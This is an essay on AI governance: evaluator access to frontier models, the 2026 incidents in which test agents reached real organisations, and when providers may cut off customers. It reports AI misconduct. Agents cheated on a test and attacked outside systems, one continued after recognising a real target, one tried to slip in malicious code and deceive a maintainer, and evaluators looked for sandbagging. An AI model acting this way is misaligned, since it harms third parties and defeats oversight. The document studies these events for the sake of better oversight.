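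The evidence supports a narrow restriction on models that would add substantially to such dangers. Developers of the most capable models could first offer them through an interface, let outside evaluators try to remove the safeguards, and publish the weights only if the altered model adds little to what attackers can already get. The evaluators would need to fine-tune the model themselves, because testing it only with its safeguards in place would miss the main risk. Most small models would need no review.

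A restriction in one country has limited effect while developers elsewhere publish equally capable models. If China adopted the limits it discussed in 2026 and the United States did something similar, the restrictions would hold back dangerous models much more effectively. Countries without large data centres would then depend even more on American and Chinese companies, unless the two governments let them download the models that passed review.

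## Granting access to test facilities and to models under test

Outside evaluators can test a published model on any hardware that can run it. To test an unreleased model, they need access from its developer and a secure facility where the test cannot harm anyone. In 2026, AI models under test broke into the systems of real organisations, showing that these facilities were harder to keep secure than many evaluators had assumed.

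### What each level of access can establish

Most outside evaluators work through an interface and cannot inspect the model's internals, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that a developer can make black-box tests much more informative. The developer can switch off the classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers) or supply a "helpful-only" model that has not learned to refuse. It can also show the evaluator the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. With grey-box access, evaluators also see some internal signals and can fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access includes the weights.

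| What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | What the model could do if it never refused |
| Version without safeguards | How capable the model is underneath | Whether it is holding back |
| Chain of thought | Whether it failed, refused or underperformed on purpose | Whether the written reasoning is honest |
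| Fine-tuning and some internal signals | How easily someone could remove its safeguards | Much of what happens inside it |
| Weights | How its internal workings produce its answers | What the developer rewarded in training |
| Training records | When a bad habit appeared and what encouraged it | How the company uses the finished model |

Suppose a model refuses to answer 50 questions about dangerous viruses. An evaluator using the public interface learns only that the safeguards held for those 50 wordings. A version without safeguards might answer 20 correctly. The chain of thought could then show whether it failed the other 30 because it lacked the knowledge or because it deliberately answered wrong, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that access to the chain of thought has let outside assessors identify sandbagging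 they might otherwise have missed.

That evidence is reliable only if training has not taught the model to disguise its reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought for this reason, but admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it accidentally did so in a fraction of its runs. It also found problems in over 10% of its training environments during a review that spring. An evaluator who saw only the finished model could not have known either fact, which is a strong argument for giving evaluators access to training records.

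Black-box tests also tend to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in response to one request in 100,000, an evaluator who tries 10,000 typical requests has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would need to try about 300,000. Grey-box access lets evaluators search more efficiently for the requests that trigger dangerous behaviour.

Some questions are about the company more than the model. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR's list of updates records that it later did the same at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A copy of the weights alone would not have been enough for either test.

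### Who tests, who pays and who can publish

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, but they test closed models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts first thought the flaws were harmless, then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also credits the two bodies with improving the company's security. Both accounts come from companies that chose to cooperate, so they provide little evidence of what happens when a developer doesn't want to.

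Outside government, METR is the best-known nonprofit evaluator. Commercial firms include Irregular, which builds cybersecurity tests, and Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors cash or free use of its models, though some decline, and says this compensation never depends on the result. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and also has a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. AVERI, an auditing institute that has examined Google DeepMind, refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR raised about $71 million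 in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money is still not fully independent, because it needs the developer's permission for its next evaluation. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR offered companies a "silent exit" from the exercise and challenged relatively few of their redactions. It openly explains that its work relies on good relationships with them.

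Developers also influence what evaluators publish. OpenAI's sample contract terms require assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treat findings from an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. If OpenAI never releases the model, the public may never learn what the evaluator found. OpenAI gave METR fairly good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, but METR (2026) disclosed in its published evaluation that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

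A better arrangement leaves a public record of disagreements and changes. METR (2026) published both its original review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated version, with an appendix setting out the differences.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages independent audits.

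Anthropic has since given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the withheld information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in the largest banks. But bank inspectors work for a government with legal powers, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

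Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will be able to publish without approval but will have less access than METR.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on OpenAI's and Apollo's descriptions, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

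| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
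| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics said this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

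The restriction on conversations matters more because OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information and disputes that it discouraged contact with evaluators. Either way, employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor about a problem, and an assessor with a laptop and a desk still needs employees to point out where to look.

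The critics are right about the pledge, but the programme is still worth having. Apollo will see training data and records of flagged behaviour, which it could not get through any public interface. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The most serious omission, which Mowshowitz identifies, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

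### What the law compels

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with fines, so it does not have to rely on voluntary pledges for access. It can demand documents from a model's provider. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

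The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model, but it does not give that power to outside evaluators such as METR or a university. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so a developer could use a powerful model for its own research for months before the Commission had a clear right to test it. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to use outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

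An Illinois law, SB 315, will require AI developers to undergo outside audits from 2028. The EU approach lets a regulator decide when to investigate, while an audit duty requires an outside review even if no regulator is suspicious. The value of these audits will depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can inspect. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its written safety policy could approve a company that follows a weak policy.

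| Basis for access | What the developer must do | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the UK and US institutes | What it has agreed to do | The institute may lose access |
| September pledges and White House accord | Nothing that evaluators can enforce | Mostly public criticism |
| EU AI Act | Provide information and, on request, access to the model | A fine |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Undergo an audit | It breaks state law |

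### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test escaped from OpenAI's own isolated environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Other developers then searched their records and found separate incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google was the last to disclose.

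| Who disclosed it | Who ran the test environment | What the models reached | Date disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Three organisations | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular | One website | 4 August |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Real people and online services | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular | One company | 5 August |
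| Google | Irregular | Three company systems | 18 September |

Four of the five disclosures by developers therefore involved Irregular, which says all four had the same cause. The machines had internet access by mistake, while the developers had told the models they were in a sealed simulation. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model attacked a real website because the fictional target happened to have the same name. Meta's announcement, covered in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), added to fears that developers could not contain their models. Those fears were partly justified, but four incidents involving one supplier's configuration mistake are weaker evidence about models than four separate escapes would have been.

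Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, only six of which were involved. A random check of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In one incident, the model recognised that it was probably attacking a real company and carried on, so evaluators cannot rely on a model to stop itself.

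The UK institute's case was different because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute has found no real-world harm.

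Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The difference is less reliable than these rates suggest because the runs were not independent: some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

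These incidents also show the danger of relying on very few evaluators. One mistake at Irregular affected four of the largest AI developers. Irregular told the developers in late July, so each company decided when to tell everyone else. In early August, Irregular declined to tell The Record whether other clients were affected (Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), and the public did not learn that Google was affected until six weeks later.

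SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that testing contracts should cover the evaluator's equipment as well as the particular test. The evaluator would record how it configured each run, so if it found a fault three months later, it could tell every client whether the fault had affected that client's tests. This would take little work compared with searching 141,006 transcripts. A rule could also require the evaluator to tell a public authority at the same time, so that disclosure did not depend on each client.

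Investigating the incidents has created another bottleneck. METR staff helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic and the UK institute both planned to have METR review their own incidents. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face case, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than human researchers'.

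### Anthropic's halt to external cyber tests

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It paused internal tests only briefly, but outside evaluators had to wait until it had written new rules for them. External tests had resumed by 31 August, so outside evaluators were unable to test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's unreleased models for up to 39 days. Anthropic could probably still test them itself for part of that time.

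The pause was reasonable, since carrying on could have harmed more companies. It also showed how quickly evaluators can lose access when a developer controls it. Under the new rules, tests normally run without internet access. Before each engagement, evaluators check that the environment is sealed and that the model can solve the task, because models facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it. They also state the limits of the exercise and monitor every run in real time.

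These precautions make sense, but they make testing more expensive, and a small evaluator may not have the staff to follow them. A test without internet access may also underestimate what a real attacker could do with the model. Anthropic will consider exceptions case by case. For tests that matter to a release decision, a few shared facilities with controlled internet access would be better than having every evaluator build its own. A developer should also delay the release if its pause prevents outsiders from finishing those tests.

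### Trade secrets and stolen models

Developers limit access mainly because a report may reveal trade secrets and because every outsider with access gives thieves another person or computer to target. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, expects rising security requirements to make access harder for evaluators to get.

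Evaluators reply that they can protect secrets and often do not need to take any with them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes regular reviews of who has access and at least one security audit a year. An evaluator can also work on the developer's machines, as METR does at Anthropic, so the weights never leave. For its work with Google DeepMind, AVERI used a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that lets an auditor examine sensitive material without everything being shared. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes "clean teams", whose members can see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions.

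This largely answers the objection about theft, because a developer that trusts hundreds of employees with sensitive systems can probably admit six more people on the same terms. Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the details that explain a risk may also help a competitor. Even so, a developer should have to name the category of information it wants to remove, and the evaluator should be free to say how the removal affects its conclusions. METR has some version of that right at Anthropic, as does Apollo at OpenAI.

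### Accredited laboratories as a model

Product safety regulators have dealt with similar problems for longer. In the United States, many electrical products used at work need certification from a laboratory that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognises. The manufacturer usually chooses and pays the laboratory, as an exporter chooses who tests its chips. But the laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests, and OSHA can inspect it and withdraw its recognition. The laboratory also visits factories after certification to check that the product has not changed. AI evaluators would likewise have to return after a major update to a model.

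Accreditation would help most by giving evaluators a body to answer to other than the developer. The accrediting body could assign evaluators to developers and pay them from a fee collected across the industry. A developer could not then reward a friendly evaluator with more work or drop a critical one. Miles Brundage, the founder of AVERI, has raised the possibility of pooled industry funding.

**Liability.** A contract for AI tests should state who must check that the environment is sealed and who compensates a stranger whose systems a model damages. The evaluator would also need insurance, which insurers might refuse to sell until the evaluator had better containment. Similar questions of responsibility arose after the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while holding a certificate from the German testing group TÜV Rheinland. The EU's Court of Justice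 ruled in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to inspect the implants or make surprise visits, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

Requiring testers to be accredited can create a queue. The EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2017, and the approved certifiers could not keep up. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. The EU later postponed its deadlines by several years. AI has far fewer products to test, but also far fewer people who can test them, and developers release new models every few months.

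Two laboratories that test the same kettle against a published standard should get nearly the same result. AI evaluators have no comparable standard for deciding whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, and a test that was difficult last year may be too easy now. Accrediting bodies could therefore start with the areas evaluators already understand, such as containment, record-keeping and conflicts of interest. They could also have two evaluators test the same model and compare the results, as accredited laboratories do with samples, before allowing anyone to certify that a model is safe.

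## Refusing, reducing or ending a customer's access

When Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests in July 2026, evaluators could do little but wait. Paying customers can often do little about losing access either. Amazon's standard cloud contract lets it close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice, and suspend one immediately if it poses a security risk. Providers usually attribute a cut-off to a shortage of machines, rivalry, safety, the law or political pressure. The reason affects how much warning customers get, since a provider that runs out of machines can often tell them in advance, while one that discovers a dangerous flaw may have to act the same day.

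### Shortage: Google and Meta

Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted to buy for Google's Gemini models. Meta used the models for customer service, advertisers' chatbots, coding, and finding scams and harmful posts, according to Thubron's *Meta has been secretly relying on Google's AI*. Mint's *Google limits Meta’s use of its Gemini AI models*, which relays a Financial Times report, says the shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal projects and affected other Google customers less severely. Meta asked its staff to use fewer tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies measure and bill AI use.

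Google's contract with Meta is private, but Google generally sells access to Gemini in two ways. A customer can reserve an amount of capacity for a fixed term, or pay for each request and share a pool with other customers. Google may reject requests to the shared pool when it is busy. If Google had cut capacity that Meta had reserved, Meta could probably have claimed compensation. The reports suggest that Meta was asking for more capacity, which Google had no obvious duty to sell. In practice, Meta could use Gemini less or turn to other models, and the limits were still in place when Thubron wrote.

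Google competes with Meta in advertising, so it also had a motive to limit Meta's access. The effect on other customers and the unusual size of Meta's order support Google's explanation. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know whether Google also cut its own teams' allocations.

### Rivalry: OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that offers AI models from several companies. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Two weeks later OpenAI gave 76 days' notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and that it chose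 the longest notice available. OpenAI would not supply newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, in the meantime.

OpenAI's stated reason was distrust. It accused Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022, of breaking an earlier contract. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that his company xAI used OpenAI's models to help train its own. That is better evidence than suspicion, but it concerns other companies that Musk controls. OpenAI praised Cursor's team and did not accuse it of breaking any rules.

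Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, objected that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5% and said the two companies were trying to resolve the dispute. Because the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel, Cursor had no obvious claim for breach, and competition law seldom obliges a company to supply a rival. Cursor's users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Anthropic also promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

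Other customers have had much less warning. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the programming tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive complained of less than five days' notice. Anthropic mentioned a shortage of compute, but one of its founders also said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access two months later, after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal tests before a major launch.

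### Safety: Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US order to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had launched only days earlier. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, without notice to customers.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Officials had described, only verbally, a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order and found that other public models could do the same work.

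A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). An Amazon researcher had found the weakness, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed on the warning, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic but also develops competing models, so officials had good reason to check the warning themselves. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own assessment, not a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

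The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Kessler acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies. That section allows interim controls by letter. But it also describes a process in which several agencies jointly identify such technologies, with public comment, so Congress seems to have expected more review than Anthropic received.

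It is also unclear whether using the models counts as an export. Reddie points out that the weights stay on American servers while people abroad send questions and receive answers. The government can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", but it has not settled whether giving access to a model counts as one.

Anthropic could apply for licences or negotiate. Suing would have been difficult, because the Act exempts export control decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions. Anthropic would have had to argue that the order was unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers.

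It chose to negotiate. On 26 June the department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic began to restore access the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the length of the standoff at 18 days. Neither side explained what technical changes had satisfied the government, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the order prevented serious harm or interrupted a useful service because of a minor flaw.

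### Law: Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Suppliers sometimes have to decide for themselves what the law requires, without a direct order like the one Anthropic had. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refining company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other online services within days.

Nayara complained that it had paid for the services and received no warning. It argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and that Microsoft was relying on its own interpretation of EU sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. The settlement left open whether Microsoft had interpreted the sanctions correctly.

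### Political pressure: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms barred the department from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

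The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. President Trump announced a government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline. Hegseth then forbade defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even for purposes unrelated to the military, so many companies stood to lose a supplier that was willing to serve them.

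In August the court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and should have heard the company before acting. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three measures had been announced. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

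Hegseth had also imposed a ban under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that ban by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now penalise any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

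The statute normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond before officials act, but Hegseth invoked an exception for urgent national security needs. The majority accepted that Anthropic could be heard afterwards. This urgency is hard to believe, since the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. Replacing software in military systems takes time, so a slow removal does not rule out a real danger. Still, the department could probably have given Anthropic a week to respond without adding much risk.

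The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but does not ban Claude across the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

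### Older rules for ending a service

Willie and Mary Craft moved into a house in Memphis with two sets of gas and electricity meters and received two bills a month. The city's utility cut off their service five times in 1973. Mary Craft took time off work to ask about the bills but could not get a satisfactory explanation.

In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that before cutting customers off, the utility had to tell them how to dispute a bill and let them meet an employee with the power to correct mistakes. The Court did not require a formal hearing, because an informal meeting would usually be enough to resolve a billing error.

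Most compute customers cannot rely on this ruling. The Crafts had a right to service because Tennessee law allowed a utility to end it only for good cause, and the Constitution applied because the city owned the utility. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Court had refused to impose the same constitutional duty on a private electricity company. A government supercomputing centre might owe its users a meeting like the one the Crafts were due, but Amazon would not unless a statute or contract required it.

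Gas pipelines have had a stronger duty. Under the Natural Gas Act of 1938, a pipeline company cannot abandon a service without the federal regulator's approval. The regulator must find that the gas supply is too depleted to justify continuing the service, or that the public interest permits ending it. This duty can outlast a contract. In *California v. Southland Royalty* (1978), the Supreme Court held that gas already committed to interstate customers had to keep flowing to them after the producer's lease expired.

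FERC relaxed this duty when it moved pipelines to contract carriage. A pipeline can now generally end a service when the contract expires, but a customer with a firm contract of at least a year at the full regulated rate can keep its capacity by matching the best competing offer. A similar rule for accelerators would let a developer keep using them after its three-year data-centre contract expired if it matched the highest bid. The developer might have to pay more, but the owner could not turn it away just because it preferred to supply someone else.

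The EU's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, mainly helps customers leaving a cloud provider. The provider can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. The provider must keep the service running during the move and let the customer retrieve its data for at least 30 days afterwards. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for switching.

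These rules would not have helped a European customer of Fable 5, because Anthropic ended the service and the customer had nowhere to move the model. A more relevant part of the Act covers terms about data that one company imposes on another. It presumes a term is unfair if it lets the company that imposed it end the contract at unreasonably short notice. A court has to consider whether the customer could realistically switch to a comparable service. The rule does not cover the rental of accelerators as such, but the same test would work well there.

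### A checklist for cutting off a customer

These older rules and the disputes of 2026 suggest six requirements for contracts and regulations:

1. The provider states its reason in writing and identifies the contract term or legal power it relies on.
2. It shows the customer the evidence, or gives secret evidence to a reviewer who has clearance to see it.
3. It gives enough notice for a diligent customer to find a replacement.
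4. It continues the existing service during the notice period, as long as the customer pays and follows the rules.
5. Someone independent of both sides can review the decision and order the provider to restore the service.
6. In urgent danger the provider can act immediately, but it must meet the other requirements soon afterwards.

The table compares the disputes with the main requirements.

| Dispute | Notice | Evidence | Service in the meantime | Independent review |
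|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta | Not public | Not public | Reduced | None known |
| OpenAI and Cursor | 76 days | Published, but about other Musk companies | Existing models only | None announced |
| Fable 5 | None | Verbal, according to Anthropic | None | None before the shutdown |
| Microsoft and Nayara | None, according to Nayara | The EU sanctions list was public | None | Nayara sued, then Microsoft restored service |
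| Pentagon and Anthropic | Three-day ultimatum | A four-page memorandum, mostly after the fact | Pentagon allowed 180 days for removal | Courts, afterwards |

OpenAI did best on notice, in large part because of its contract. Before signing, a customer that depends on a rival should therefore negotiate a long notice period and a clause on what happens if another company buys the customer.

Independent review is the hardest requirement to get from a private provider. A customer that wins a contract case usually receives money. Cloud contracts often exclude lost profits and cap damages at about a year's fees, so the money is little help to a developer that has missed a product launch. A contract could instead name an arbitrator who can decide within a few days and order the provider to continue the service.

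A provider that turns away a new customer should have lighter duties, because the applicant has not yet built a business around the service. A written reason would usually be enough. The applicant could use it to correct a mistake about who owns the applicant's company, for example, and a regulator could use it as evidence if the provider kept rejecting its own competitors. Small providers could use a short standard form and a shared arbitrator to keep costs down.

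### How much notice is enough?

Suppose a developer rents 2,000 H100s and stores 5 petabytes of data with a cloud provider. A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, and each byte is eight bits. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, the transfer takes:

5 × 10¹⁵ × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ = 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days

A real transfer would be somewhat slower, and it would take about 46 days over a 10-gigabit link. But finding new accelerators during a shortage may take months. Suppose the developer needs six weeks to find a supplier and agree a contract, ten weeks for the supplier to install the machines, and two weeks to test its software on them. The developer can copy the data while it waits, so the whole move takes 18 weeks, or 126 days.

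| Notice | Days without accelerators |
|---|---|
| 30 days, as in Amazon's standard contract | 96 |
| 76 days, as OpenAI gave Cursor | 50 |
| 90 days, as in Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX | 36 |
| 126 days | 0 |

A notice period based on the time needed to copy the data would leave this developer without machines for four months. Even ordinary servers can take weeks to replace. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending it over violent posts, and Parler stayed offline for roughly five weeks, partly because other companies didn't want to host it. An AI developer with a bad reputation also faces that risk.

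The right period depends on how quickly the customer can replace the service. A customer with eight accelerators might replace them in days. Cursor already offered other companies' models, so 76 days was probably generous. Anthropic's 90 days look short, because few suppliers could replace hundreds of thousands of accelerators in that time. BIS also chose 90 days for data centres that need a licence to keep serving Chinese companies, without knowing how quickly those customers could move.

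Contracts could tie the notice period to current delivery times instead of fixing a number of days. Every three months, an independent body could publish the typical wait for clusters of different sizes, and the notice period would follow it, up to a limit of perhaps six months. The customer would have to show that it was looking for a replacement.

Providers could object that long notice forces them to keep serving a customer at an old price. If the developer in the example pays $2.00 an hour and the market price is $2.74, the provider would lose about $3.4 million in revenue over the additional 96 days. The contract could let the provider charge the market price after the first 30 days, so that the developer would pay more but could keep working.

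### Would review delay urgent safety action?

A provider that discovers a customer using its model to break into hospital computer systems should not have to wait for an arbitrator before cutting off access. Even a few hours could matter, and warning the customer might help it hide evidence or copy data. Gas companies similarly shut off the supply when there is a leak and discuss it with the customer afterwards.

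Under the exception for urgent danger, the provider or official could likewise cut off access at once, give a written reason within 24 hours and send the evidence to a reviewer within three days. The reviewer would decide within seven days of the cut-off whether it should continue. If the evidence never arrived, the restriction would end automatically.

This timetable would not have delayed the Fable order. If a reviewer had sided with Anthropic on the seventh day, customers could have regained access to the models about 11 days earlier. If the reviewer had sided with the government, Anthropic would have known what it needed to fix. The reviewer could also have considered narrower measures, such as blocking only cybersecurity requests.

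Reviewers can make mistakes, and restoring a dangerous model too soon could do more harm than keeping a safe one offline for another week. The reviewer should therefore be able to restore access in stages, starting with trusted customers, as the government did with Mythos. The reviewer would also need technical experts with security clearance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has such experts, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. A court or a panel outside the department would be more independent.

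The greater risk is that officials will call everything urgent. The exception should apply only while serious harm could happen before an ordinary notice period ends. Under this test, the Pentagon would have had to explain why it could keep Claude in its systems for months but could not wait for Anthropic's reply. OpenAI gave Cursor long notice, which suggests that it saw no immediate danger either.

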